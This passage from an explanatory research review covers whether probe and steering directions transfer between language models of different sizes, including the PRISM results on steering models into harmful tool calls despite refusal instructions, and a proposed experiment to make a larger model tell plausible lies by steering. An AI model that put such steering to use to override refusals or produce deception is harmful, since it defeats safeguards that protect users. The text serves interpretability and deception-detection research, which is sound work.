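The descriptions also mostly reflected the text the models had read. Vitenko found about 960 places per comparison where the small and the larger model read the same passage but differed in how likely they were to start a check. This difference correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.19) with the difference in their descriptions. If the same is true of deception, a borrowed autoencoder might describe a situation that invites lying without showing whether the larger model was about to lie.

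### When shuffled labels work better

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studied a behaviour closer to deception. Its scenarios ask a model to use software tools to discriminate, invade privacy, deceive or manipulate. In each of three small models, the researchers found a direction associated with making the harmful tool call. They then used a map fitted only on harmless requests to translate that direction into a larger model from the same family. The table shows how much steering raised the rate of unsafe calls when the models had instructions to refuse them.

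| Models | Direction from the small model | Direction from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | +76.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | +3.6 points | +7.4 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | +27.5 points | +76.8 points |

Steering with the large model's own direction should indicate the largest effect a transferred direction could have, but in Qwen it had almost no effect. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each direction, so the columns don't compare directions at equal strength.

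Random directions changed the rates by at most 1.6 points, which suggests that the translated directions carried specific information about unsafe behaviour. But in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a direction built from shuffled labels raised the rate of unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the translated direction did. The Llama result therefore can't show that both models share a signal for unsafe actions. Shuffled labels may still produce a direction along which activations vary a lot, and pushing activations along it may disrupt refusals. Most random directions miss these high-variance parts of activation space, so they are an easier control to beat.

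The size of the effect also depended on which model judged the replies. Steering the large Llama away from unsafe calls reduced them by 12 points according to one judge and by 39 according to another.

### Truthfulness across model families

Sadeghi and Becker's study is the closest in subject to deception, although it compares model families instead of sizes. They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of their three models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probes had. Transferred steering directions kept 44 to 69% of the effect of the target's own directions for truthfulness, and 65 to 93% for sentiment.

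This suggests that models are more alike in how they represent a concept than in how it influences their answers, but the two percentages measure different things. An AUROC near 1 hardly falls even when the gap between true and false answers narrows a lot. When Sadeghi and Becker measured that gap instead, probes kept only 65 to 79% of it and transferred better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases, compared with 11 by AUROC. The imperfect maps may account for some of the steering loss.

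A transferred direction can also steer a model without matching the model's own direction. Two sentiment directions translated into Gemma were almost perpendicular to Gemma's average-difference direction, or pointed slightly away from it, but had at least 70% of that direction's steering effect. So a similar change in behaviour doesn't prove that two models use the same direction.

### Comparing the steps instead

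Researchers can also compare models without a map between them, by working out which components perform each step of a task in one model and then looking for components that do the same jobs in another. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They compared circuits, the smallest sets of connected components that reproduce most of a model's performance on a task, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout pretraining.

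One task was to complete sentences such as "After Ana and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and a last group copies the remaining name, "Ana". Experiments that disabled heads and measured the drop in performance showed that models from 160 million parameters up relied on broadly the same steps, and kept doing so as training continued.

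However, the heads that performed the task changed during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, but the model continued to perform well. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, and the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked a type of head that the others used.

A mechanism can therefore keep following the same procedure even if its parts change, and researchers who track only one direction might wrongly conclude that it has disappeared. But these were simple tasks in one model family, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show different trends. Lying is such a task, and researchers would need to identify the steps behind it in at least one model before they could test whether those steps persist.

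### The missing test on deception

As of December 2026, literature searches had found no study that translates a deception direction between model sizes and checks whether it makes the second model lie. PRISM compares sizes but measures harmful tool calls, and Sadeghi and Becker measure a preference for true answers in models of similar size. The steering experiments on deception each use only one model.

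One test could start with an activation direction that reliably makes a small model give plausible false answers to questions it can answer correctly. Researchers would use text unrelated to deception to fit a map from the small model's activations to a larger model's. They would then compare the effect of the translated direction with that of a direction derived from shuffled labels and one found directly in the larger model. They would need to count only plausible false answers to questions the larger model otherwise answers correctly, because adding almost any direction strongly enough can produce wrong answers.

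Even a clear success would show only that the direction can make the larger model lie. To find out whether the model normally uses the direction, researchers would also have to remove it while the model was lying without steering. If the lies continued, the model would have at least one other way to produce them.
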